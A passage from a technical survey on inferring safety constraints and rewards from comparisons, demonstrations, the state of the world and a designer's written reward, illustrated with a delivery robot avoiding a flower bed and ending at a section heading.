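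Hugessen and colleagues compared plain IRL with ICRL on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where most of the limits concern the robot's position. Plain IRL broke the limits less often than the benchmark's version of ICRL by most measures. An improved version of IRL also earned more reward before its first violation. It kept the learned cost near zero on the expert's trips, estimated future reward and future cost separately, and periodically reset part of the policy's training. But results varied widely between runs, and the IRL agents used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the ICRL agents. Hugessen and colleagues accept that they haven't shown IRL to be better in general.

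In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare ICRL with inverse reward correction, a simpler approach that learns a term to add to the known reward. They find that the correction needs fewer samples but may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Transferring a constraint avoids much of this problem. In the delivery example, the couriers gave up 3 minutes, so a correction slightly larger than 3 fully explains their behaviour, but it fails on the estate where crossing the flowers saves 8 minutes.

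The two results can be reconciled. Hugessen and colleagues recommend learning the cost by IRL and then using it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each new task. The danger that Yue and colleagues identify comes from keeping the old weight, which a designer can avoid however they learned the cost.

The learned function still has to penalise behaviour rather than reward it. IRL could fit the couriers' behaviour equally well with a bonus for using the paved path, and a constraint built from that bonus would send the robot down the path even when its delivery was elsewhere. Hugessen and colleagues therefore bias the learned costs towards positive values. They argue from theory that such costs will transfer to other tasks, but their main experiments use each cost only on the task it was learned from.

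### When no reward can express the limit

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that IRL can't guarantee safety for some constrained problems. Suppose the residents tolerate one crossing in ten deliveries, and the best policy within that limit crosses on exactly 10% of trips. A reward makes this policy optimal only if crossing and not crossing are worth the same, in which case crossing on every trip is also optimal. So every reward that explains the expert's behaviour also permits a policy that crosses ten times as often as the residents tolerate.

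A second proof concerns several tasks that share a penalty. Suppose crossing gains 3 points with an ordinary parcel and 8 with an urgent one, and the expert again crosses on 10% of trips in both cases. The first task requires a penalty of exactly 3 and the second exactly 8, so no single penalty explains both. Kim and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their method, because each task has its own multiplier.

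Both examples depend on a budget above zero. If the residents tolerate no crossings, a large enough penalty is safe in any problem with finitely many states and actions, and IRL could in principle find it. Most of the limits in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments likewise allowed no violations. Their policies also included a bonus for randomness, which gives a unique solution where policies would otherwise tie. The impossibility proofs therefore apply to limits on how often or how much, and give little reason to avoid using IRL to learn that something is forbidden outright.

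Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals of certain features. If every cost is a linear function of those features, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, because its cost is a weighted average of their costs. CoCoRL therefore treats a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

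For example, three couriers might average the following amounts per delivery.

| Policy | Crossings | Minutes in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| First courier | 0 | 0 |
| Second courier | 0 | 2 |
| Third courier | 0.1 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.05 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 0.1 | 2 |

Candidate A lies halfway between the second and third couriers, so it must be safe. Candidate B stays within the highest value that any courier reached on each feature, but CoCoRL rejects it because the residents might have a limit on the two nuisances combined that every courier respected and B would exceed. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than CoCoRL's can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

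This caution reduces performance. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues show that the loss disappears as demonstrations accumulate if the experts are at least approximately optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as those of future tasks. The number of demonstrations needed may rise steeply with the number of features. The safety guarantee holds even if the experts aren't optimal, but it requires features that capture the limit. If the features omit the state of the flowers, a policy can pass the check and still ruin them. In gridworlds and a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned constraints that kept driving safe and carried over to other tasks and environments, while methods based on IRL often produced unsafe policies.

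### Learning a limit without breaking it

The ICRL training loop finds forbidden actions by letting a policy try them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real flower bed. ICSDICE, an earlier method, avoids live trials by learning from recorded data, but it needs recordings of behaviour besides the expert demonstrations, and these may include violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proposes CF-KKT, which learns a constraint from safe expert demonstrations alone. It assumes a known, differentiable reward and near-optimal experts.

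The "KKT" part refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. With cost $c \le 0$ for allowed behaviour and a multiplier $\lambda$, they are

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(s,a) = 0, \qquad -\nabla r(s,a) + \lambda \nabla c(s,a) + (\text{terms for the dynamics}) = 0.$$

When the expert is not on the boundary of any constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and no small change in the expert's actions would increase the total reward. If a small change would increase the reward but the expert doesn't make it, $\lambda$ must be positive and the expert must be exactly on a boundary. For instance, if a courier walks along a line and could save time at every point by stepping further left, the boundary runs along that line.

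Zhang and colleagues first fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded steps, then train a neural network $\hat c$ to approximately satisfy the conditions on those steps. Very negative values of $\hat c$ on those steps would place the limit too far away, so an extra term prevents them. The exact conditions link each step to the next, but enforcing those links made training unstable, so the method treats each step separately.

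The conditions apply only where the expert went, and everything there is safe. For examples of unsafe behaviour, CF-KKT takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions, and simulates the result with the learned dynamics. It keeps an alternative if

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

is higher than for the expert's own actions from the same starting point. $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come, so that a dash into a dead end doesn't count as an improvement. The network then learns to give the alternatives it keeps an average cost above a positive margin.

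A short proof supports this step. If a better alternative broke no limit, the expert could have taken it, continued as well as possible from where it ended, and done better overall, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal. So every better alternative breaks a limit somewhere. This is the inference about the couriers, applied to one stretch of a trip at a time. The proof requires a perfectly optimal expert, the true dynamics and the true value of future reward, none of which is available in practice. It also shows only that at least one step in each better alternative is unsafe, whereas the training raises the average cost of all the steps. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the steps in the selected alternatives were unsafe.

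They tested the method in four simulated mazes with obstacles of different shapes. To score each learned map, they divided the area unsafe on both the learned and true maps by the area unsafe on either. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Every method marked its highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe, so these scores reflect which places it ranked as most dangerous, not whether it set the limit at the right level. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time in forbidden areas fell in all four mazes, from 17% to 4% in one and from 14% to 8% in another.

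In five harder tasks with simulated robots, CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of less careful behaviour. CF-KKT still had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. In the task with the largest reduction, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps, while the return dropped from 1,257 to 1,130. The return rose in two tasks. The claim that CF-KKT needs no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. The policies came from a later stage that used the constraint to filter recorded steps, and that stage would have had nothing to remove if all the recorded behaviour had been safe.

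When the designer knows the form of the limit and lacks only a number, Zhang and colleagues can solve for that number directly from one demonstration. A separate experiment shows that the accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the expert. In one task, they put a boundary at −2.98 when the true value was −3. In another, with the same true value, they put it at −2.05, which forbade almost a whole unit of safe ground. The demonstrations in that second task were further from satisfying the optimality conditions.

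The learned dynamics are another weak point, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated alternatives leave the expert's route, where the model has the least data. A model fitted to couriers who never stepped on the flower bed must extrapolate how fast anyone could cross it. If it predicts that crossing the soil is slow, the shortcut will not look like an improvement, and the method will have no basis for marking the flowers as off limits.

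## Inferring constraints from the state of the world and from the stated reward

Comparisons and demonstrations require someone to question people or watch them, but the state of the world can be evidence of a constraint without either. The flower bed lies on the quickest route across a busy estate and has no tracks in it, so people have probably been going out of their way to spare it. The designer's reward is also evidence, even though it doesn't mention flowers. The designer wrote it with a particular estate in mind, and if that estate had no flowers, the reward could leave them out even if the designer would want them spared.

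### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned the observation about the flower bed into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They suppose that a person, Alice, acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived, and that the robot sees only the state $s_0$ she left behind. Her reward in a state $s$ is $\theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists features such as the number of broken vases and $\theta$ contains their weights. Like the experts in maximum-entropy inference, she favours high-reward actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of the present state is the sum over every past that could have led to it:

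$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. Suppose that each trip across the estate uses either the 7-minute path or the 4-minute shortcut over the flowers. Each minute reduces the reward by one point, and each crossing of the flowers leaves a visible track and reduces the reward by an unknown $w$. People then keep to the path with probability $\sigma(w-3)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the bed is unmarked after $N$ trips with probability $\sigma(w-3)^N$. For 10 trips, this probability is 28% if $w=5$ and about one in 17 trillion if nobody minds about the flowers ($w=0$).

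The algorithm improves its guess by following the gradient. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)}\left[\sum_{t} f(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_\theta(s_{-T})\right],$$

where $s_{-T}$ is the state in which a possible past begins, and $\mathcal{F}_\theta(s_{-T})$ is the total of each feature that Alice would be expected to produce from there if $\theta$ were her real reward. The gradient therefore compares what she must have done with what she would have done under the current guess. In the example, every past that fits the unmarked bed contains no crossings. Under a guess of $w = 0$, people would have crossed 9.5 times in ten trips, so the penalty rises steeply. At $w = 5$ they would have crossed 1.2 times, so it still rises, but more slowly.

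As with unanimous comparisons, the penalty would keep rising for ever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, which makes extreme weights less plausible. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the most probable penalty is 2.5 after one trip, 5 after ten and 7 after a hundred. The inferred penalty therefore depends on how long people have had the chance to do damage, as well as on how much they mind the damage. After one trip, the penalty is too small to deter a robot that would save 3 minutes.

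The inferred reward is of little use alone, since the robot starts in the very state that it rates most highly and will usually do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the specified reward:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

They tuned $\lambda$ for each method. A designer who has forgotten the constraint would find that harder, because they could not tell from the specified reward whether a given $\lambda$ protects the flowers. They also tried centring the prior on the specified reward instead of adding the two rewards. This performed about equally well, but it assumes that Alice's own reward resembles the one she gave the robot, which is doubtful because she probably wrote the robot's reward to get something changed.

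### Five rooms and two penalties

Another way to avoid side effects is to penalise the robot for having an impact, regardless of what people want. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties. The deviation penalty, $\lambda\,\lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$, grows with the distance between the current features and those the robot found on arrival. The reachability penalty applies when the robot makes other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows which methods behaved as Alice wanted when RLSP knew where she had started.

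| Room | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, train included in the reward | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Batteries, train left out of the reward | no | no | no | yes |
| Far-away vase | no | yes | yes | no |

In the vase room, the robot's shortest route to a purple door goes through a vase. Alice had walked around the vase on her way to a different door, so RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases. It also inferred a slight preference for carpets, because her likely routes crossed them. Both impact penalties also protected the vase.

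The next room adds a toy train that circles a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty counts changes in the train's position even though the train moves on its own. The robot using this penalty immediately broke the train, which kept it in one place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain the present state. The reachability penalty also worked, because a broken train can never run again.

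In the apple room, the specified reward is zero. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP inferred from this that she wanted apples in the basket, and its robot continued picking them. The robot picked no apples under either penalty.

The battery room has a train that stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. The room started with two batteries and one is left, while the train is still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so its robot delivered the last battery even when the specified reward mentioned only the door. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage, so they allowed it only when the specified reward included the train and the penalty's weight was small. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because either preference would have led her to do nearly the same things. That mistake was harmless here,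 but it could matter in a house where the batteries had another use.

In the last room, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about vases, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and its robot walked straight through the vase. An object's state is evidence about people's wishes only if they had some reason to disturb it.

Better-designed penalties avoid the absurd result with the train. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), a recent example, compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment, so that the robot isn't blamed for changes it didn't cause. Attainable utility preservation, another penalty, asks how much an action reduces the robot's ability to pursue a range of possible rewards. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information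 from multiple sources*, use a version that counts only losses:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\right)\right],$$

where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the reward $r$ that the robot can still expect after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Delivering the battery would still count as a loss, because some possible rewards favour keeping it. No choice of baseline removes this problem, since a penalty on lost options has no information about which options people want to keep. The advantage of a penalty is that it needs no history, which is why both of them saved the far-away vase.

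### What the robot has to assume about the past

RLSP did better in the last room when Shah and colleagues replaced Alice's known starting point with a uniform distribution over all possible ones. Some of the possible pasts then began at the purple door, from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. The intact vase was now evidence that she cared about it, so the robot avoided it. The change also removed the spurious preference for carpets. But it weakened the inferred penalty in the ordinary vase room, because in many of the added pasts Alice had no opportunity to break anything.

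The robot also needs an estimate of how long people have been acting. If the estimate is too short, almost any goal could explain the state, and the robot falls back on the specified reward. If it is too long, the robot can still infer limits but not tasks. A vase still intact after 100 steps is stronger evidence that Alice cares about vases, whereas two apples collected in 100 steps suggest that she hardly wanted apples. This asymmetry favours using RLSP for constraints. Shah and colleagues also doubt whether a robot should act on inferred tasks, since it might pick apples when Alice had asked for something else.

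RLSP can't infer preferences that people haven't acted on. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, for example, but they didn't put it there. The state of the world can also fall short of what people want. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, give the example of a room that is messy because its owner, Bob, is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumes Bob arranged the room as he likes it would infer that he doesn't mind the mess. They add that RLSP assumes a single person, while a real environment results from the actions of many people, each limited by what the others do.

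### From grid worlds to simulated robots

The original algorithm sums over all possible pasts by dynamic programming, which is feasible only in a small world with known rules and hand-written features. The 2021 version, Deep RLSP, samples pasts instead. It trains one network to predict the action that led to a given state, and another to predict the previous state from that action and the given state. Alternating between them simulates the past backwards from $s_0$. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, using a policy suited to the current reward, and moves the weights towards the features of the backward runs and away from those of the forward runs. If the current weights imply that Alice likes broken vases, the forward runs break the vase and the backward runs cannot, so the update lowers the weight on broken vases.

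A third network learns the features by compressing each state into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. The reward stays linear in those numbers because a single state contains too little information to train a free-form reward network, which might learn to reward that exact state.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave the method a few states from the expert's runs. The table shows the true reward each method earned when given ten states, averaged over three runs. "Average features", a much simpler method, rewards resemblance to the observed states and ignores how they came about. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the expert's actions.

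| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Average features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| One-legged hopper (a fall costs reward but doesn't end the run) | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

The simple method succeeded in three of the four tasks, which suggests that simulating the past contributed little in those three. The states include joint speeds, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what running requires. Simulation mattered more for less obvious skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, although the cheetah sometimes fell over, and the simple method learned nothing similar. With hand-written features, Deep RLSP also solved every grid world that the exact algorithm had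 solved, whereas the simple method failed in several of them.

None of the simulated-robot tests involved a side effect. They used snapshots of an expert in the middle of its task, which are quite different from an estate that people have lived in for years. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train and simulated at most ten steps into the past when learning skills, because errors accumulate. Ten steps would be far too few to cover the years of care that a flower bed can show.

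Later work has mostly pursued the same aim with demonstrations. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) separates a "common-sense" reward, shared by all tasks, from the reward for each task. Shah and colleagues had suggested a similar split for RLSP, so that the robot would learn what Alice protects without taking on her tasks. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) finds pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain, then prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the difference. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that such inference is still unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences about single choices and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. When it had to plan directly from demonstrations of someone washing fruit before cutting it, it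 often skipped the washing, but it included that step more often if it first wrote down the rule.

### The specified reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from the designer's stated reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers usually test a reward in some environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The resulting reward is good evidence of what they want in those environments, but weak evidence about anything the environments didn't contain. In their example, a designer tests a robot on dirt paths and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, for which the reward contains no penalty. A reward with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in testing, so the designer could equally well have wanted the robot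 to avoid lava.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express true utility, and $\tilde M$ the environment used for testing. The designer is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave in $\tilde M$, as judged by true utility:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi(\tau \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right].$$

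Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features of a trajectory, $\tilde\phi$ is their average when the robot follows the written reward in testing, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible true reward in light of the written one:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

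The normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over all the rewards that the designer might have written.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot could write either a reward for speed alone or one that also subtracts 5 for crossing flowers, and that true utility includes that penalty with probability 50%. The designer writes the speed-only reward. If the test estate had no flowers, both rewards would have produced the same trips, so the probability that true utility includes the penalty stays at 50%. If it had a shortcut through a flower bed that saved 3 minutes, then with $\beta = 1$ a designer who didn't care about the flowers would choose the speed-only reward with probability $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.95$. A designer who did care would have seen the robot flatten them, for a net loss of 2, and would choose that reward with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1) \approx 0.12$. The probability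 of the penalty then falls to 11%. The robot therefore needs a record of where the designer tested it to determine whether the omission is fairly good evidence of indifference or no evidence.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The posterior does not decide what the robot should do. If the penalty has a probability of 50%, its expected size is 2.5, so the 3-minute shortcut is still worth +0.5 on average. A robot that maximises expected reward would drive over the flowers, because averaging the possible rewards discards the uncertainty that IRD has just worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of possible rewards from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

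$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\tau).$$

The worst case for the shortcut is a loss of 2 compared with the path, so the robot keeps to the path.

Comparing the shortcut with the path can change the robot's choice. Suppose one sampled reward subtracts 1 per minute and 5 for the flowers, while another subtracts 4 per minute and nothing for the flowers. The path scores −7 and −28, and the shortcut scores −9 and −16. The shortcut has the better worst case in these raw scores, so the robot crosses the bed. Measured against the path, the shortcut scores −2 and +12, so the robot stays off. As with learned costs, the choice of zero point makes no difference to ordinary reward maximisation but can change what a cautious robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from testing worked best. They think this was because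 their new environments resembled the old ones, and they expect the right choice to vary. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another approach, which favours actions whose reward varies little across the samples.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method, IRD, in a grid world called Lavaland. The map used to test the reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the map where the robot then had to work also had 5% lava. The experiments measured how often the robot touched lava when it followed the written reward literally and when it used IRD with worst-case planning.

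In the simplest version, lava had its own feature, and IRD reliably kept the robot away from it. Another version gave the robot two sensors that had always agreed in testing. On the new map, lava produced the same reading as the target on the first sensor and the same reading as grass on the second. A robot that took its reward literally would head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor. The IRD robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to the target, where both sensors agreed. The method can therefore protect against reward hacking as well as forgotten side effects.

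The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer built the reward from examples of dirt, grass and target. When the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, IRD still avoided the lava, because some rewards that fitted the designer's testing equally well gave lava cells a very low score. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, so a robot relying on the labels would treat lava labelled "target" as a target.

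The experiments used simulated designers, and no person wrote a reward and then judged the outcome. They therefore test the inference and the planning, but not the assumption about how designers make mistakes. In the two versions with ready-made features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the written reward at random, whereas a real designer who forgot about lava would probably leave its weight at zero.

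### Objections to inverse reward design

Finding $\tilde Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved in testing under every reward the designer might have written, and each of these is a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of rewards or replace IRD with an inverse reinforcement learning problem. In the second approach, the robot acts as if it had seen $\beta$ expert demonstrations with the features $\tilde\phi$, then infers the reward behind them. This takes less computation. It also shows that a written reward carries only modest information, since with $\beta = 10$ it counts for as much as ten demonstrations in the test environment.

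The possible rewards must also include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear functions of chosen features. They point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no linear reward would describe what the designer wants. The robot could then be confident and wrong, the failure IRD is meant to prevent.

The most practical objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. It avoids anything new if some sampled reward makes it bad enough, so the robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold as well as from lava. On the estate, it would refuse to use a newly paved short cut. The robot also becomes more cautious as more rewards are sampled, even though its beliefs stay the same and the number of samples is arbitrary. In the case where the penalty's probability is 11%, a set of ten samples includes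 the penalty 69% of the time, and a set of fifty almost always does.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the uncertainty by asking the designer for a separate reward in each of several environments and treating each one as a further observation. This also makes the designer's job easier, because each reward has to work in only one environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be the key to solving the problem. For example, a robot that stopped at the paving and asked about it would not need to be as cautious the next time it encountered paving.

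Recent theory gives another reason for a robot to ask questions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also treat a written or learned reward $\hat r$ as a limited message about the true reward $r^*$. If the message has $k$ bits, then $k \geq I(r^*; \hat r)$, the mutual information between the two rewards. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Their agent takes its reward literally, unlike an agent using IRD. But the worst-case reward of a trajectory, computed once from a fixed set of samples, is also a fixed score for outcomes. Worst-case planning may therefore be a better objective than the written reward, but it doesn't obviously avoid catastrophe if their conditions hold. A robot that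 keeps asking questions continues to receive information, which their model of a single fixed reward doesn't represent.

### One formula for four kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that all these methods make the same kind of inference. A person picks an option $c^*$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, often without thinking of it as a choice, and a "grounding" function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour that a reward can score. The probability of the choice is

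$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[r(\tau)]\right)}.$$

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour behind each option | Example on the estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trips shown | The trip itself | A resident prefers the video of the path |
| Demonstration | Every trip the courier could have made | The trip itself | A courier takes the path |
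| State | Every state the estate could be in | The pasts that end in that state | The flower bed has no tracks |
| Specified reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in testing under that reward | The designer rewards only speed |

With two options, the common formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With every possible trip as an option, it is the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations. When the choice is a specified reward, it gives IRD. Inference from the state of the world fits the formula less exactly, because Jeon and colleagues average the reward over possible pasts, while RLSP adds up the pasts' probabilities. Take the five routes that couriers could use in the earlier example, with a penalty of 5 for either route over the bed. RLSP gives a probability of 0.88 that the bed is unmarked after one trip. The common formula gives 0.76, and it gives the 10-minute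 road route as much influence as the 7-minute path. RLSP's version seems more sensible here, since few couriers would have gone by the road.

The formula also shows where each method is most likely to go wrong. In a comparison, the developer knows exactly which two options the person saw. For the other kinds of evidence, the developer has to guess the set of options, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. If the couriers never noticed the shortcut, it wasn't one of their options, so the unmarked bed is no better evidence of a constraint than their trips.

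If pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of evidence would be most informative to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also lets the robot request different kinds of feedback in different parts of its environment.

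Multiplying the probabilities that two methods assign to each reward is risky when one method's model of human behaviour is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers with high confidence that she wants toast, and the other that she wants cake. Every possible reward therefore gets a very low probability from at least one of them, and the product depends on those tiny probabilities. RLSP instead adds the two rewards, which produces a single compromise and doesn't show that the sources disagreed.

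Their alternative, multitask inverse reward design, simulates a set of trajectories, some planned for one reward and the rest for the other. It infers a single reward that explains the whole set, then repeats this with different proportions to get a range of possible rewards. If a robot in the training environment follows any reward in this range, using the same slightly random planner that the inference assumes, it achieves at least as much true utility as it would under the worse of the two original rewards. That is the best guarantee possible without knowing which source is wrong.

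They tested it in a simulated kitchen where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The robot used the impact measure above to avoid giving up options that any plausible reward valued. With multitask inverse reward design, it made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. A variant that treats errors in each weight separately also allows for the possibility that both strong preferences are mistakes, and with it the robot left the flour alone. Making dough is more useful if at least one reward is right about its strong preference, but waiting is better if both are wrong.

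## What the data leave undetermined

More data help only when the remaining candidate rewards predict different choices. A developer could record the couriers for ten years and still be unable to tell some rewards apart, because the same trips are best under each of them. People's behaviour also reflects both their aims and their mistakes, and a record of behaviour doesn't show which is which. If a harmless feature appears alongside the constraint in every example, the system may learn a constraint on that feature instead.

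### Rewards that make the same trips best

Take the reward that subtracts one point per minute and 5 for crossing the flower bed. Now add a charge of 5 for reaching the edge of the bed and a refund of 5 for leaving the edge. The refund cancels the damage, so the new reward seems to forbid going near the flowers but allow driving over them. Yet every complete trip earns the same total as before, because a robot that reaches the edge also leaves it. This change is an example of potential shaping, which replaces a reward $R$ with

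$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action and the potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is −5 at the edge and 0 everywhere else. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every trip from there. Shaping is therefore harmless, even on a new estate, as long as the reward takes account of where each step ends.

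Moving reward between the possible results of one action is more dangerous. Suppose couriers sometimes walk along a wet verge and slip onto the flowers one time in ten. If the true reward is −5 for slipping and 0 for staying upright, using the verge has an average reward of −0.5. A reward of +22 for slipping and −3 for staying upright has the same average, since 0.1 × 22 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.5. The couriers can't choose whether they slip, so they would behave identically under either reward. If heavy rain then raises the chance of slipping to one half, the average becomes −2.5 under the true reward and +9.5 under the other.

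Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that demonstrations do not bound this error. If a new environment changes the odds of an action's outcomes, then for any value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. A sensible learner would not choose +22 for a slip, but preferring rewards of small magnitude doesn't solve the problem. The smallest pair of rewards that fits is about −0.55 for staying upright and −0.06 for slipping, which puts nearly all the penalty on the harmless outcome because it is more common. After the rain, those rewards give the verge a value of −0.3.

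Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data leaves open even when there is an unlimited amount of it.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by a perfect expert | Anything that keeps the expert's actions best | Yes |
| Trips by an expert who errs at random | Shaping, moving reward between results, and any change to steps out of reach | Yes |
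| Comparisons of complete trips, with random errors | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and any change to steps out of reach | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, with random errors | Any change to impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, without errors | Rescaling, sometimes other changes that preserve the order, and any change to impossible steps | Not always |

A perfect expert's behaviour narrows down the possible constraints least, and is consistent even with a ban on everything the expert did not do. Comparisons of clips narrow them down most. Residents who see one clip of a courier slipping and another of a courier staying upright can show which result they mind, which the couriers' trips could not reveal. Random errors again add information about how far apart two options are. However, the result for clips assumes that people can compare clips of any length, even a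 single step against nothing, that they see every possible step, and that their errors follow the model exactly.

Most of this ambiguity therefore doesn't matter for a robot that stays on one estate. If the robot will move, Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data sources that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, which always reduces the ambiguity. They add that most sources leave similar aspects undetermined within one environment, so collecting data in several environments is more promising. For example, couriers who use the verge in both dry and wet weather reveal its value at two different probabilities of slipping, and only one pair of rewards for slipping and staying upright fits both values.

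### When a known limit hides the reward

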